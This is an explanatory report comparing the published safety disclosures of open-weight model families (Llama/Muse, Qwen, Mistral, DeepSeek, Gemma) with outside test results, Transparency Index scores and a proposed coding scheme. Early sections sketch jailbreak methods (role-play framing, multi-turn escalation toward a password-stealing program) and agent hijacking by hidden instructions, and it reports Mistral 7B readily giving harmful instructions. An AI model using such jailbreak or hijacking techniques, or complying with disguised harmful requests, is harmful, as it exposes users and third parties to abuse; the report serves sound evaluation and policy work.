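# Do the safety disclosures of open-weight models match how the models behave? A comparison of Llama, Qwen, Mistral, DeepSeek and Gemma

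## What is compared, and what agreement would mean

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights, or trained parameters, are available for anyone to download, run and modify. Proprietary models stay under their creators' control (CNA, *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks*), and users normally reach them through the company's app or programming interface. An open-weight release includes less than an open-source one. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) point out that most developers of open models publish the weights but not the training code or data.

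Developers who release model weights usually also publish which risks they considered, which tests they ran and which protections they added. Together, this information is the developer's safety disclosure. The measured behavior is what academics, government institutes and security companies record when they run the released models. Developers write their own disclosures and want them to look good, so it makes sense to compare the disclosures with the measured behavior. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) bases its advice to the state's governor on the motto "trust but verify", meaning that companies publish safety information and independent parties check their claims.

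### The five developers

Meta, the American owner of Facebook, became known for open models through its Llama family. In April 2026 it started a new family, Muse, in a clean break from Llama, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026). The first Muse model was proprietary. Kitson (2026) reports in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* that Meta has since released two Muse models with open weights, the small Muse Glimmer in August 2026 and the much larger Muse Spark Open in October, but wants to keep its more advanced system, Muse Wonder, proprietary.

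Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud company, develops Qwen. In January 2026, Chae and colleagues listed the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing model weights. Qwen models made up 19.2% of the list. Google's Gemma, the open-weight counterpart to its closed Gemini models, made up 3.4%. DeepSeek, also Chinese, is best known for its reasoning model R1.

Mistral AI, a Paris company founded by former Google and Meta employees, released its first model, Mistral 7B, in 2023. Its newest, Mistral Large 4, has about a trillion parameters, and the company put the weights on Hugging Face on 29 October 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*).

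Each family name covers many models of different sizes and ages, so any comparison has to name the exact release. Mistral opened a preview of Mistral Large 4 through its own interface on 6 October, then trained the model for three more weeks before releasing the weights, so the preview was a different model from the one people can download. On Mistral's own chart, the share of malicious cyber requests that the model declined rose from 95% to 97% between the preview and the release.

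### Documents, tests and filters

A model card is a short document that a developer publishes with a model to state its uses, test results and limits. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the format in 2019. Chae and colleagues found a card of some kind for 498 of their 500 models, but a card can be very short. Mistral's card for Mistral-7B-v0.3 has a line on the enlarged vocabulary, some installation instructions, and a three-sentence "Limitations" paragraph.

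A technical report is the longer paper in which a developer describes how it built and tested a model. Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* of 2025 is an example.

A model refuses when it declines to do what the user asked. 404 Media's *$260 Million AI Company Releases Undeletable Chatbot That Gives Detailed Instructions* describes a reporter's test of Mistral 7B in the model's first days. When he asked how to beat his wife, the model declined and pointed him to a therapist. When he asked how to attack a woman in the street, it gave him seven steps. A tester can learn very little from one refusal, so testers report a refusal rate, the share of harmful requests that a model declines. Mistral reports a refusal rate of 96.6% for Mistral Large 4 on malicious cyber requests.

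A jailbreak is a prompt or conversation designed to make a model answer a request it would normally refuse. Suppose a model declines to write a program that steals saved passwords. The attacker might ask again, posing as a novelist whose hacker character has to type out the program on the page. Or the attacker might start with harmless questions about how browsers store passwords and work towards the program over ten turns.

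The attack success rate is the share of such attempts that get the prohibited output, so lower is safer. If 30 of 200 attempts succeed, the rate is 15%. Subtracting the refusal rate from 100% doesn't reliably give this number, because testers often measure refusal on plainly worded requests and attack success on disguised ones, and a model that refuses most plain requests can still comply with many disguised ones. An answer that isn't a refusal can also be useless to the attacker because it is vague or wrong.

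A guard model filters prompts or answers and is separate from the main model's weights. FriendliAI, a company that hosts models for others, describes a guard model from Mistral with 3 billion parameters. It reads a prompt or an answer and returns a yes-or-no classification with a confidence score. Whoever runs it sets the score above which the system blocks the text.

Guard models make safety results harder to interpret, because a tester can measure the main model alone or with its filter. MLCommons' *Mistral Large 24.11 with output moderation (Recipe)*, a results page from an industry consortium's safety benchmark, reports a rating for the model and the moderation together. That rating doesn't show how safe the model is when someone downloads the weights and runs them without moderation.

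### What changes when the weights are public

A company that runs a model on its own servers can monitor how people use it, close accounts, add filters, or replace the model. It can do none of this to copies that people have downloaded. Chae and colleagues note that open-weight developers, unlike closed providers, often lack practical means to monitor, detect or remedy what others do with a model. A developer may forbid certain uses in a license or usage policy, but it cannot see whether people running the model on their own computers comply.

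Mistral 7B was an extreme case because Mistral released it as a torrent, a file that users pass directly between their own machines. As 404 Media explained, nobody can delete or alter such a file while at least one person is still sharing it. Mistral did publish a better version, but people who prefer the old one can keep using it.

A downloaded model also comes without the filters that run on the developer's service, as Meta's two releases of Muse Spark show. Before applying safeguards to the hosted model, Meta judged that the model's abilities in chemistry and biology likely reached the "high risk" category of its own framework (*Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report*). It then added several layers of mitigations and released the model inside its Meta AI assistant. Any layer that runs on Meta's servers does not protect a copy run elsewhere. Meta therefore had to build more of the protection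 into the weights of the downloadable version, and *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) mentions "additional safety post-training" (further training after the main run) for this reason.

Even protection inside the weights lasts only until someone changes them. Hugging Face's page for Mistral-7B-v0.3, a small model, lists 838 derivatives, made up of 371 adapters, 377 fine-tuned versions, 85 compressed versions and 5 merges with other models. Mistral's three sentences on limitations were not about any of these. Chae and colleagues expect documentation to go missing or out of date as models pass from one developer to the next. A fair comparison therefore starts with the weights exactly as the developer released them. How well their safeguards survive modification also matters a good deal for an open-weight model, but it has to be measured separately.

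In 2023 Mistral argued that open models would let public institutions and private companies audit AI systems for flaws, and it was right that open weights make testing easier. When a tester holds the weights, the developer cannot quietly update the model between two runs, and a second team can repeat the test a year later on the same file. This advantage disappears if the tester goes through a hosting company. Seven outside platforms offered Muse Spark Open on its first day, and any of them could add its own filters or instructions, so a careful test report states who ran the model and with what filters and instructions.

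### Three meanings of agreement

The question of whether a developer's disclosure matches its model's behavior can mean any of three things, called here reproduction, effect and prediction. Each needs different evidence.

Reproduction means that outsiders repeat a published test and get about the same result. Outsiders can try to reproduce Mistral's 96.6% because the company released the weights and named the sources of its test prompts. These were the cyber-related prompts in JailbreakBench, StrongREJECT and AgentHarm, three public collections of harmful requests and tasks. news.at's *Mistral Large 4* points out that all the test values come from the manufacturer.

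To try to reproduce Mistral's result, an outsider would still need to know which prompts Mistral counted as cyber-related, which of the model's three reasoning modes it used, who or what decided that an answer was a refusal, and how the refusal rates were averaged. For example, if a model refuses 100% of the prompts in a set of 20, 95% in a set of 40 and 90% in a set of 140, the average of the three rates is 95%, but the model has refused 184 of the 200 prompts, or 92%. Both figures are correct, and a team that computed one could wrongly conclude that it had failed to reproduce the other.

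Effect means that a safety process the developer describes has made an observable difference to the released weights. Meta, for example, says it gave Muse Spark Open additional safety training. Its announcement describes the results as strong safeguards but gives no figures, and refers readers to the model card and to a fuller evaluation report still to come. The cleanest test would compare the same model before and after the extra training, but outsiders can rarely do that because developers seldom release the earlier version. According to Arab48's *ميتا تتيح "ميوز سبارك" للتنزيل والتشغيل المحلي* (2026), which relays a report by SiliconANGLE, Muse Spark Open builds on Muse Spark 1.2, a model that Meta offers through its own services. A difference between the two could come from the training or from any filters Meta runs around the hosted model.

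A model may also refuse harmful requests because of its developer's training or because of another model's influence. DeepSeek, for example, made its distilled R1 models by training small Qwen and Llama models on a larger model's answers. Chae and colleagues complain that developers rarely disclose such influences in any standard way, so a user cannot tell where a model's refusal style comes from. Good behavior is therefore weaker evidence that the developer's own process works than it first appears. Bad behavior is stronger evidence about that process, which was supposed to produce refusals and evidently did not produce enough.

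Prediction is the claim that developers that disclose more release safer models. Testing it means ranking the developers by disclosure and by their models' measured behavior, then checking how closely the two rankings agree. One source for the disclosure ranking is the Foundation Model Transparency Index (the Index), which scores developers on 100 yes-or-no disclosure indicators. A single model cannot settle the question, and with only five developers, one unusual case could change the result.

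A model can pass on one of these meanings and fail on another, as Mistral 7B did. Mistral's public announcements of the model's release did not mention safety. Paul Röttger, an AI safety researcher, compiled a list of 178 questions with the model's answers, and he and 404 Media found that it would readily discuss the benefits of ethnic cleansing or give instructions for suicide. After Röttger posted about this, Mistral added a sentence to its release page and to Hugging Face saying that the model had no moderation mechanisms.

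That sentence was nearly true. 404 Media found that the model refused some requests, so it had few restrictions rather than none. The sentence also refers to the Instruct version, which Mistral tuned to follow instructions, and appears on that version's card in Microsoft Azure's *mistralai Mistral 7B Instruct v01*, whereas 404 Media names the tested model as Mistral-7B-v0.1. The sentence is a statement rather than a test score, but if we extend reproduction to cover it, it passes, because a reader who believed Mistral would have expected roughly what the testers found. We can't check effect, because Mistral described no safety process. On prediction, the case counts against the hypothesis, because adding one honest sentence improved Mistral's disclosure without making the file people had already downloaded any safer.

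The opposite combination is just as possible. A developer might publish long reports and claim a refusal rate of 95%, while outsiders measure 85% and its more secretive competitors reach only 60%. Outsiders would have failed to reproduce the claimed rate, but the developer that disclosed the most would still have released the safest model, as predicted.

### Two explanations for fuller disclosure

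Röttger complained that Mistral had either run no safety evaluations on Mistral 7B or decided not to release them, and he could not tell which from outside. Microsoft Azure's catalogue page *Mistral Large 24.11* leaves the same uncertainty. Its fields for safety techniques, safety evaluations and known limitations are all marked as not supplied by the provider, so Mistral may have done little safety work, or done it and left the form blank.

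Full documents raise a similar doubt. Chae and colleagues discuss "safetywashing", in which an organization creates an appearance of safety through disclosures and metrics that do not make its systems meaningfully safer. Even without intending this, a developer may produce documents that are better than its safety work, simply because it is good at producing documents. Some developers may therefore disclose more than others either because they do more safety work or because they are better at documentation.

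Disclosure may be a sign of safety work, because a developer that has run more tests and built more protections has more to report. If so, models from developers that disclose more should refuse more harmful requests and resist more attacks when outsiders test them.

Disclosure may instead depend on whether a company has the staff, routines and legal clearance to produce thorough documents, whatever its safety work. If so, the length and detail of the documents should vary with the kind of company that wrote them, and should be of little help in predicting how its models will behave.

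Meta and Google employ safety researchers as well as lawyers and documentation writers, so either company could publish long reports and release cautious models even if the length of a report doesn't predict how cautious the model is.

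## Recording what the five developers publish about safety

Safety documents vary widely in length. Meta's report on the hosted Muse Spark runs to more than 150 pages, while Mistral described the limitations of Mistral-7B-v0.3 in three sentences. Length doesn't show whether a developer tested the weights it released, what it measured, or how often the model failed. To find that out, someone has to read the documents and record their contents consistently enough that a second reader would record the same things.

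### Counting safety words in 500 model cards

The method that takes the least work is to have a program search the documents for words. Chae and colleagues did this for their 500 most-downloaded models, with a word list based on the risk categories of NIST, the American standards institute. They report that 376 models (75.2%) had safety-specific fields in their cards and that 106 (21.2%) had a use policy, a set of rules about what people may not do with the model. The search found words about information security in the documentation of 288 models, words about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in 256, and words about harmful bias in 183.

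The number of safety words in a card was more closely related to the developer than to the model's popularity or technical characteristics. Cards from Meta and Google had many such words, while Qwen's had few. DeepSeek and Mistral each documented some models thinly and others better. When the researchers grouped the cards by the similarity of their text, several developers' cards formed clusters of their own. Downloads accounted for less than 1% of the variation in word counts between cards (R² < 0.01).

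The low R² seems to support the documentation-capacity explanation, since a company that wrote more when more people were exposed to a model would have fuller cards for its popular models. But the 500 cards reflect far fewer than 500 separate decisions. Qwen alone supplied 96 of them, and if one team uses the same template for dozens of models, downloads will vary while the text stays the same. The low R² shows that developers don't adjust their cards to a model's audience, but it doesn't measure how much safety work they did.

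The number of models counted as having a use policy depends heavily on whether Qwen's policy is included. Alibaba has a usage policy for Qwen, but Chae and colleagues left it out because the Qwen cards don't refer to it. Including it would raise the count from 106 models to 202, or 40.4%. Both figures are defensible, since the policy exists but someone who reads only the card won't learn of it. Any scheme for recording disclosure therefore has to state which documents to check.

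The word list causes more trouble. Any word beginning with "capabilit" counts towards the weapons category, and "capabilities" also counts towards information security. "Environment" counts towards environmental harm, and "synthetic" towards obscene and abusive content. A card that describes a model's coding capabilities and its use of synthetic data therefore scores in three risk categories without mentioning a risk. The sentence "We did not test for cyber, chemical or biological risks" scores in two. Mistral's admission that Mistral 7B had no moderation mechanisms contains none of the listed words, though it is probably the most useful safety information in the model's card.

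A word count also can't distinguish a warning from a finding. Chae and colleagues themselves complain that many cards warn that a model "may generate harmful content" without describing a test, a failure or the conditions under which the safeguards weaken. Using a program is reasonable for hundreds of cards because it can screen them for such language in minutes, but for five developers, reading is feasible and gives a better answer.

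### Scoring how much detail developers give

For *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) had people read 186 reports that developers published when releasing a model and 248 sources that appeared after release, 211 of which came entirely from outsiders. They also interviewed ten people from organizations that develop models.

The readers looked for seven topics: bias, sensitive content such as hate speech, uneven performance across groups of people, environmental cost, privacy, financial cost, and the working conditions of data labelers and content moderators. A report scored 0 on a topic for no mention, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for concrete results with little about the method, and 3 for enough detail to understand the result properly. Two people scored 390 of the items independently, and a lead author settled their disagreements.

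Developers' own reporting averaged 0.77 on this scale, while outside evaluations averaged 2.64 and scored higher in all seven topics. In the researchers' regression, the odds of a higher score were roughly 9 to 106 times as high for outside evaluations as for developers' own reporting, depending on the topic.

Some of that gap comes from how the team gathered its material. It included developers' release documents whatever they contained, so a report with no bias evaluation scored zero for bias. But it found outside studies by searching for evaluations of each topic, keeping peer-reviewed papers and public leaderboards, so almost every outside source had something to score. The comparison supports the conclusion that an outside study of bias usually explains its evaluation better than a developer's paragraph on bias does. It doesn't show that outsiders cover the average model more thoroughly,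 and Reuel and colleagues find that outside attention goes mainly to prominent models.

They conclude that developers' own reporting has declined, especially on bias and environmental cost. The average score for release reports was 1.25 in the third quarter of 2022, 0.50 a year later, and 0.28 in the second quarter of 2025. It rose to 0.66 in the next quarter, the last in the sample, when the score for sensitive content rose from 0.55 to 1.36. On their own, these averages are weak evidence of a trend. The 2022 figure covers four models and the 2025 low covers 22, and the average can fall because more of a quarter's models come from developers who report little, even if no developer has changed its habits.

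Comparisons within one company avoid that problem and show the same pattern. Reuel and colleagues found strong reporting on bias for Meta's OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2 models, but only vague mentions of it for the most recent Meta release they examined. They found similar declines at Google and Anthropic, which makes the closed Claude models.

A company may publish a shorter report and still be testing its models. One interviewee from a for-profit developer said that companies still give bias reasonable consideration, but "it's something we downplay" in the current political climate. Another said that firms leave out environmental figures because they don't want to look bad. Ten anonymous interviews can't establish how common this is, but they make it plausible that disclosure could fall while testing continues. That would weaken any link between what a company publishes and how its models behave.

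Google averaged 1.30, Meta 1.18, DeepSeek 0.77, Alibaba 0.33 and Mistral 0.32. A third of Meta's total comes from environmental reporting, which is unrelated to whether Llama refuses harmful requests. On sensitive content, the topic closest to refusals, Google scored 2.00, Meta 1.75, DeepSeek 1.20, Mistral 0.45 and Alibaba 0.40, so only Alibaba and Mistral switch places.

Neither set of figures can replace a record of the five open families. Nine of the 15 Google models in the sample were closed, so Google's average isn't a score for Gemma. The study also leaves out cyberattacks and biological weapons. The readers scored how fully a developer described an evaluation without judging the evaluation's quality.

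### Eight questions for each release

A record meant for comparison with outside safety tests has to cover particular releases and ask about the things that outsiders measure. The reader takes the model card, the technical report and any separate safety report that the developer published with the release, and answers each of these questions with "yes", "partly" or "no":

1. Does the developer name the risks? "Yes" requires a specific harm that this model could cause or assist, such as help with a cyberattack. A general warning about harmful content earns "partly".
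2. Did it test this release for safety before publishing the weights? If the developer infers the result from a test of another model, the answer is "partly".
3. Does it give the test set, the judge and the figures? The judge is the person or program that decided whether an answer was harmful. All three earn "yes", and one or two earn "partly".
4. Does it name outside testers? They must have tested safety, and an unnamed "external expert" earns "partly".
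5. What protections does it describe? The reader gives one answer for protections trained into the weights and another for a separate guard model.
6. Did it test for dangerous capabilities, such as knowledge useful for biological weapons? A risk rating without results earns "partly".
7. Did it test the model after fine-tuning? "Yes" means that the developer trained the model further, as a user might, and measured whether the safeguards survived. A statement that it took steps against malicious fine-tuning earns "partly".
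8. Does it state known failures? The developer has to describe in words a kind of request or situation in which this model fails. A list of things that any language model might get wrong earns "partly".

Several of these questions follow the safety card template that Chae and colleagues propose for open-weight models. The template has separate lines for plain harmful requests, paraphrased requests, role-play and gradual escalation over several turns. It also has places to record the size of the test set, the judge, the date and how much effort it took to remove the safeguards by fine-tuning.

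The template prioritizes a model's ancestry, meaning which other models supplied its training data or judged its answers, and makes benchmark results optional. That suits a company deciding whether to build on a model. Benchmark results matter more for comparing disclosures with measured behavior, because outsiders can try to reproduce a figure only if the developer has published it.

Two readers will still disagree unless they share rules about evidence. Each answer needs the passage that supports it and the date of the document. DeepSeek, for example, added a safety evaluation to its R1 paper after releasing the model, so an undated "yes" would wrongly imply that the first users had it. A quotation in someone else's work is enough to show that a passage exists, but confirming that a document lacks one requires reading the whole document. If the only evidence is a quotation or summary, any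 question it doesn't answer stays open.

Once both readers have finished, they should use Cohen's kappa to check how far their agreement exceeds chance. If each answers "no" to 80% of the questions and "yes" to the rest, they would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the questions even by answering at random in those proportions. If they actually agree on 90%, they exceed chance by 22 percentage points out of a possible 32, which gives a kappa of 0.69. The percentage of matching answers is not enough here because missing information is so common that two careless readers who mostly write "no" will look reliable.

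### Meta's documents, from Llama 3 to Muse Glimmer

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical report on Llama 3, has a section that covers safety in pre-training, fine-tuning and the model's use in products. In safety fine-tuning, Meta trained the model to follow safety policies while remaining helpful. Meta also examined how well its safety measures worked across languages, in long prompts and when the model used tools.

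Meta then assessed whether Llama 3 gave "uplift" to people planning cyberattacks or chemical and biological weapons. Meta defines uplift as the additional risk compared with existing technology, such as web search. It also used red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. The section ends by describing classifiers that check the model's inputs and outputs. The report therefore gets a "yes" for naming risks, for testing dangerous capabilities and for both kinds of protection.

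*CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024), a companion paper on cybersecurity, shows why the two kinds of protection need separate answers. Llama Guard is a guard model that Meta fine-tuned from the smallest Llama 3, which has 8 billion parameters. Using it to filter both prompts and responses reduced how often Llama 3 complied with requests for help with cyberattacks, by 50.4% for the largest version and 53.9% for the 70-billion-parameter version. If a model had complied with 40 out of 100 such requests, a 50.4% reduction would leave about 20.

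The filter also blocked some requests that it should have let through. When Llama Guard checked both requests and answers, the false refusal rate on borderline requests was 10%, compared with 2% when it checked only answers. A person who downloads Llama 3 without Llama Guard doesn't get the filter's protection or the false refusals it adds.

For later Llama models, the available passages show Meta assigning more of the safety work to others. *Death by a Thousand Prompts*, a Cisco security report by Chang, Conley and colleagues (2025), quotes Meta's document for Llama 3.3 as putting developers "in the driver seat to tailor safety for their use case". Llama 4's license includes a use policy, and Chae and colleagues note that breaking the policy can end the license. The policy lists what Meta forbids but contains no answers to the eight questions about what Meta tested.

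Meta's next open-weight release after Llama 4, Muse Glimmer, came 16 months later, according to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Glimmer* (2026). It has 30 billion parameters and is meant to work as an agent on a user's own computer, planning tasks and operating other software. Its model card, Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, has a safety section with about 500 words and one table. The card also lists limitations and includes two safety results in its main benchmark table.

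The four areas of risk Meta names are content safety, agentic risk, privacy and what it calls preparedness. Content safety covers refusals of harmful requests. Agentic risk includes irreversible actions taken without confirmation and agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in data the agent reads so that it does the attacker's task instead of the user's. Preparedness covers chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over the model.

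The card has no refusal rate, which is the most obvious figure for outsiders to check. Meta writes that it built adversarial test sets and evaluated systems combining Muse Glimmer with "those safeguards to filter input prompt and output response". The card mentions no specific safeguards before this point, so the sentence may have come from another document. It describes tests of the model with unnamed filters and gives no result for the combination or for the weights alone.

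Meta publishes figures for privacy and agent hijacking alongside its own measurements of a Gemma and a Qwen model of similar size. On Siren AgentDojo, the hijacking test, the attack success rate was 28.4% for Muse Glimmer, 25.6% for Gemma4-31B and 40.3% for Qwen3.6-27B. On CI Memories, which tests whether a model handles personal information appropriately, their violation scores were 26.4, 12.1 and 53.4 respectively (lower is better). Gemma beat Meta's model on both measures, but scored slightly lower for usefulness in the hijacking test and clearly lower for coverage in the privacy test.

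Meta deserves credit for publishing a comparison it lost. The figures for Gemma and Qwen are Meta's disclosure, so they don't count toward a "yes" for Google or Alibaba on any question. The card gets "partly" on the question about test set, judge and figures because Meta names the tests and gives the scores but doesn't identify the judge. The card refers readers to a separate report for more detail.

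For dangerous capabilities, Meta reports results on six benchmarks of scientific knowledge and laboratory problem-solving. Higher scores mean a more capable and potentially more dangerous model. Muse Glimmer scored 86.5% on the biology questions of WMDP, which test knowledge relevant to weapons, against 85.9% for Gemma4-31B and 84.8% for Qwen3.6-27B. On VCT, a virology test, it scored 37.0%, between Qwen's 33.7% and Gemma's 43.5%. Kimi K3, a larger open-weight model from another developer, scored higher than Muse Glimmer on all six.

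Meta concludes that Muse Glimmer is "unlikely to materially enable new threats" because its abilities are about average for its size and below those of larger open-weight models. This is a reasonable argument about the effect of one more release, but a weak argument that the model is safe, because it would excuse any model less capable than the most dangerous one already available. Meta adds that a second set of tests, on the practical obstacles facing real attackers, also put the risk at "moderate or lower", but the card gives no scores for these tests.

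Meta did not separately assess Muse Glimmer for cyberattacks and loss of control. It inferred the same "moderate or lower" rating because Muse Glimmer is broadly weaker than Muse Spark 1.0, which had received that rating in both areas. Under the coding rules, such an inference counts as "partly", even if it is correct.

Muse Glimmer is coded "yes" for protections trained into the weights because Meta trained it on curated examples of safe behavior, used reinforcement learning that penalized policy violations and rewarded helpful answers to legitimate requests, and added synthetic data about handling personal information. It is coded "partly" for a separate guard model because Meta strongly recommends additional guardrails but doesn't name any.

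The card names no outside safety tester. Meta gave Artificial Analysis access before the release, but for benchmarking, and Artificial Analysis highlights a general capability score. Coding only for outside access would have produced a "yes" here.

Meta also reports no safety test after fine-tuning, although it lists fine-tuning as one of the purposes of the full-precision weights. For the compressed versions that the card accompanies, Meta measured the loss of accuracy on 15 common benchmarks, which was 1.0% for the smaller version and 0.2% for the larger, but it gives no separate safety results. People with ordinary hardware will mostly run these versions, and they have to assume that compression preserved the refusals as well as it preserved accuracy.

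The card scores "partly" on known failures. Meta warns of inaccurate or biased answers, errors in multi-step reasoning and weaker performance in some languages, but most of these warnings could appear in the card of any model this size. The attack success rate of 28.4% is more specific, but it does not count here because failures must be described in words, and the rate has already counted under the question about figures.

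Muse Glimmer also changes how Meta restricts use. It is Meta's first model under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source license, according to Artificial Analysis. Chae and colleagues argue that the rights this license grants are too broad to leave legal room for restrictions on use. Meta's card still mentions a usage policy, but if they are right, it is much harder to enforce than the one built into the Llama license. Alibaba is in the same position with Qwen.

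### What Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and Google acknowledge

Chang and colleagues make the broadest claim about the other developers' documents. They note that Google, Meta and two other companies described steps to reduce malicious fine-tuning, then write that Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral "did not acknowledge safety or security in their technical reports". In context, this could mean only that the three companies did not address malicious fine-tuning, but read literally, it means they did not address safety at all.

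Cisco's own evidence contradicts the broad reading for Mistral. Chang and colleagues cite the Hugging Face card for Mistral Large 2, and elsewhere in the same report they quote the card's "Limitations" section as stating that the model "does not have any moderation mechanisms". This is a poor safety disclosure, but it does address safety and warn the user. It counts as "partly" for known failures because it describes a missing protection but not what the model does as a result.

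Mistral was publishing more about safety by the time it released Mistral Large 4. It reported that the model refused 96.6% of malicious cyber requests. This disclosure gets a "yes" for naming a risk and for testing the release, but only a "partly" for the test set, judge and figures, because it doesn't identify the judge. A cyber refusal rate isn't a test of dangerous capability, since a model may refuse to write an exploit that it is able to write.

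For DeepSeek, Chang and colleagues tested V3.1 but cite the technical report for the earlier V3. Their claim may be true of that report but not of the company as a whole. Reuel and colleagues gave DeepSeek's five models an average of 1.2 for sensitive content, so at least one model scored above 1, which means its release came with concrete results on sensitive content. According to Chae and colleagues, DeepSeek also attaches use restrictions, including one on military use, to the license for its non-distilled models.

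The claim comes closest to the truth for Alibaba, where the document at issue is the *Qwen3 Technical Report* by Yang, Li and colleagues (2025). Reuel and colleagues gave ten Alibaba models an average score of 0.4 for sensitive content, or four points in total, so at least six of the ten had nothing on the subject. All ten scored zero on bias. By these figures, Alibaba usually leaves safety out of its release documents, though the average doesn't show which models had something to report. Chang and colleagues don't cite Alibaba's usage policy, which includes rules on high-risk uses and the protection of minors.

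Google's documents for Gemma 3, by contrast, mention "rigorous safety protocols" and a "low risk level" for misuse, according to Chang and colleagues, who also list Google among the companies that described steps against malicious fine-tuning. Those steps justify a "partly". The two phrases count for very little by themselves, because "rigorous" is Google's own assessment and a risk level is a conclusion. A reader would need to see the tests behind them before answering "yes" to any question.

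Chang and colleagues use these documents to help explain their attack results. They infer from Alibaba's silence that the company gave safety less emphasis, and suggest this as a possible reason why Qwen3 did badly. They likewise connect Gemma's better results to Google's emphasis on alignment. They may be right, but silence in a report doesn't show how much safety work a company did. Anyone testing whether disclosure predicts behavior has to code the documents without looking at the attack results, or their expectations will influence the coding.

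The table gives the answers that these documents and quotations support. "Open" means the evidence doesn't settle the question, which is different from a "no".

| Release | Yes | Partly | No | Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | Risks named; protections in the weights; separate guard model; dangerous-capability tests | – | – | Safety tests of each release; full details of test set, judge and figures; outside testers; tests after fine-tuning; known failures |
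| Llama 3.3 | – | Tests after fine-tuning (Meta describes steps only) | – | All other questions |
| Muse Glimmer | Risks named; tests before release; protections in the weights; chemical and biological capability tests | Test set, judge and figures; separate guard model; cyber and loss-of-control ratings; known failures | Outside safety testers; tests after fine-tuning | – |
| Gemma 3 | – | Tests after fine-tuning (Google describes steps only) | – | All other questions |
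| Mistral Large 2 | – | Known failures (no moderation mechanisms) | – | All other questions |
| Mistral Large 4 | Cyber risk named; tests before release | Test set, judge and figures | – | All other questions |
| DeepSeek V3 | – | – | – | All questions; Chang and colleagues report no acknowledgment of safety |
| Qwen3 | – | – | – | All questions; Chang and colleagues report no acknowledgment of safety |

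## Reading the Transparency Index scores

Filling the open cells in that table would take a close reading of every document for every release. The Foundation Model Transparency Index is less detailed but already covers all five developers. (A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that others can build on.) The latest scores are in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), as no 2026 edition had appeared by early December 2026. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2026) is the journal version of the same paper. Stanford's 2026 AI Index, a separate survey of the whole field, repeats the 2025 average, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026).

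Google scored 41 out of 100, just above the 13-company average of 40.69. DeepSeek scored 32, Meta 31, Alibaba 26 and Mistral 18. One passage in the paper mistakenly gives Meta 28 points. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), the team's summary of the results, gives 31, and the 13 totals average 40.69 only if Meta has 31.

### How the team scores a company

Each of the 100 indicators is a question about what a developer has made public. A sufficient answer earns one point, and a partial or missing answer earns none. The 34 upstream indicators cover what goes into a model, such as training data, labor and computing power. The 30 model indicators cover the model itself, including its design, abilities, risks and release. The 36 downstream indicators cover what happens after release, such as who uses the model, what the developer forbids and how it handles incidents.

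The Transparency Index team scores one flagship model per company. Google and Meta wrote their own reports, with an answer for each indicator. For Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral, the team wrote the reports from company websites, model cards, papers and other public sources. An AI agent searched the same kinds of sources separately, and the team checked its findings. The agent found information that the human searchers had missed on 14 downstream indicators for Alibaba and 12 for Mistral. Both searches may have missed some relevant passages, so a zero for any of these three companies can mean that nobody found the disclosure.

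Two team members then independently scored every indicator for every company. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 items and settled the other 138 by discussion. As with the coding of model cards, the percentage is inflated because zeros are so common. At this stage the average company had about 31 points. Two people who said "yes" at random to 31% of the items would agree on about 57% of them, so the scorers' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was roughly 0.75, a good level for judgments of this kind.

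Each company received its scores and had a week to send a first reply. On average, companies clarified, corrected or updated their disclosures on 18.9 indicators, and their scores rose by 9.71 points. Compared with that increase, the one-point gap between DeepSeek and Meta is negligible, and even Google's nine-point lead over DeepSeek is not large.

One of the paper's lead authors, Kevin Klyman, joined Google in October 2025. Wan and colleagues state that all the scores were final by then and that he took no further part in the project.

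### Where the points come from

Every indicator counts equally. Meta earned a point for naming its web crawler and explaining how websites can block it, and another for estimating that training Llama 4 caused 1,999 tons of greenhouse gas emissions. Publishing a risk evaluation would also have earned Meta one point.

On a generous count, 35 of the 100 indicators relate to safety. The other 65 include all 34 upstream indicators, those on the model's design, access to it, its capabilities, how many people use it and for what, and most of those on how the company released it. The 35 include one on risk thresholds, the levels of risk at which a developer would hold back a model or test it further. Another 24 cover monitoring after release, rules for the model's behavior, protections around the model, acceptable use and accountability. Some of these have little to do with safety, such as whether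 users can send feedback and whether the developer publishes the standing instructions it gives the model.

Wan and colleagues group the remaining ten indicators under "Risks" and "Model Mitigations". These indicators come closest to what outsiders measure when they run a model.

The five on risks cover:

- a list of the risks the developer considered
- an evaluation of those risks before release, with results published at release
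- the code and prompts needed to repeat that evaluation
- the outside organizations that evaluated the model before release
- the parties the developer hired to evaluate risks

The five on mitigations cover:

- a list of the measures the developer took after the main training run to make the model safer
- the risk that each measure addresses
- test results from before and after those measures
- the code and prompts needed to repeat those tests
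- security against theft or unauthorized release of the weights

| Developer | Product scored | Total (of 100) | Risks (of 5) | Mitigations (of 5) | All ten | What earned the points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 2.5 | 41 | 1 | 2 | 3 | List of risks; list of mitigations; security of the weights |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 | 32 | 1 | 1 | 2 | List of risks; list of mitigations |
| Meta | Llama 4 | 31 | 1 | 0 | 1 | List of risks |
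| Mistral | Mistral Medium 3 | 18 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Security of the weights |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3 | 26 | 0 | 0 | 0 | None |

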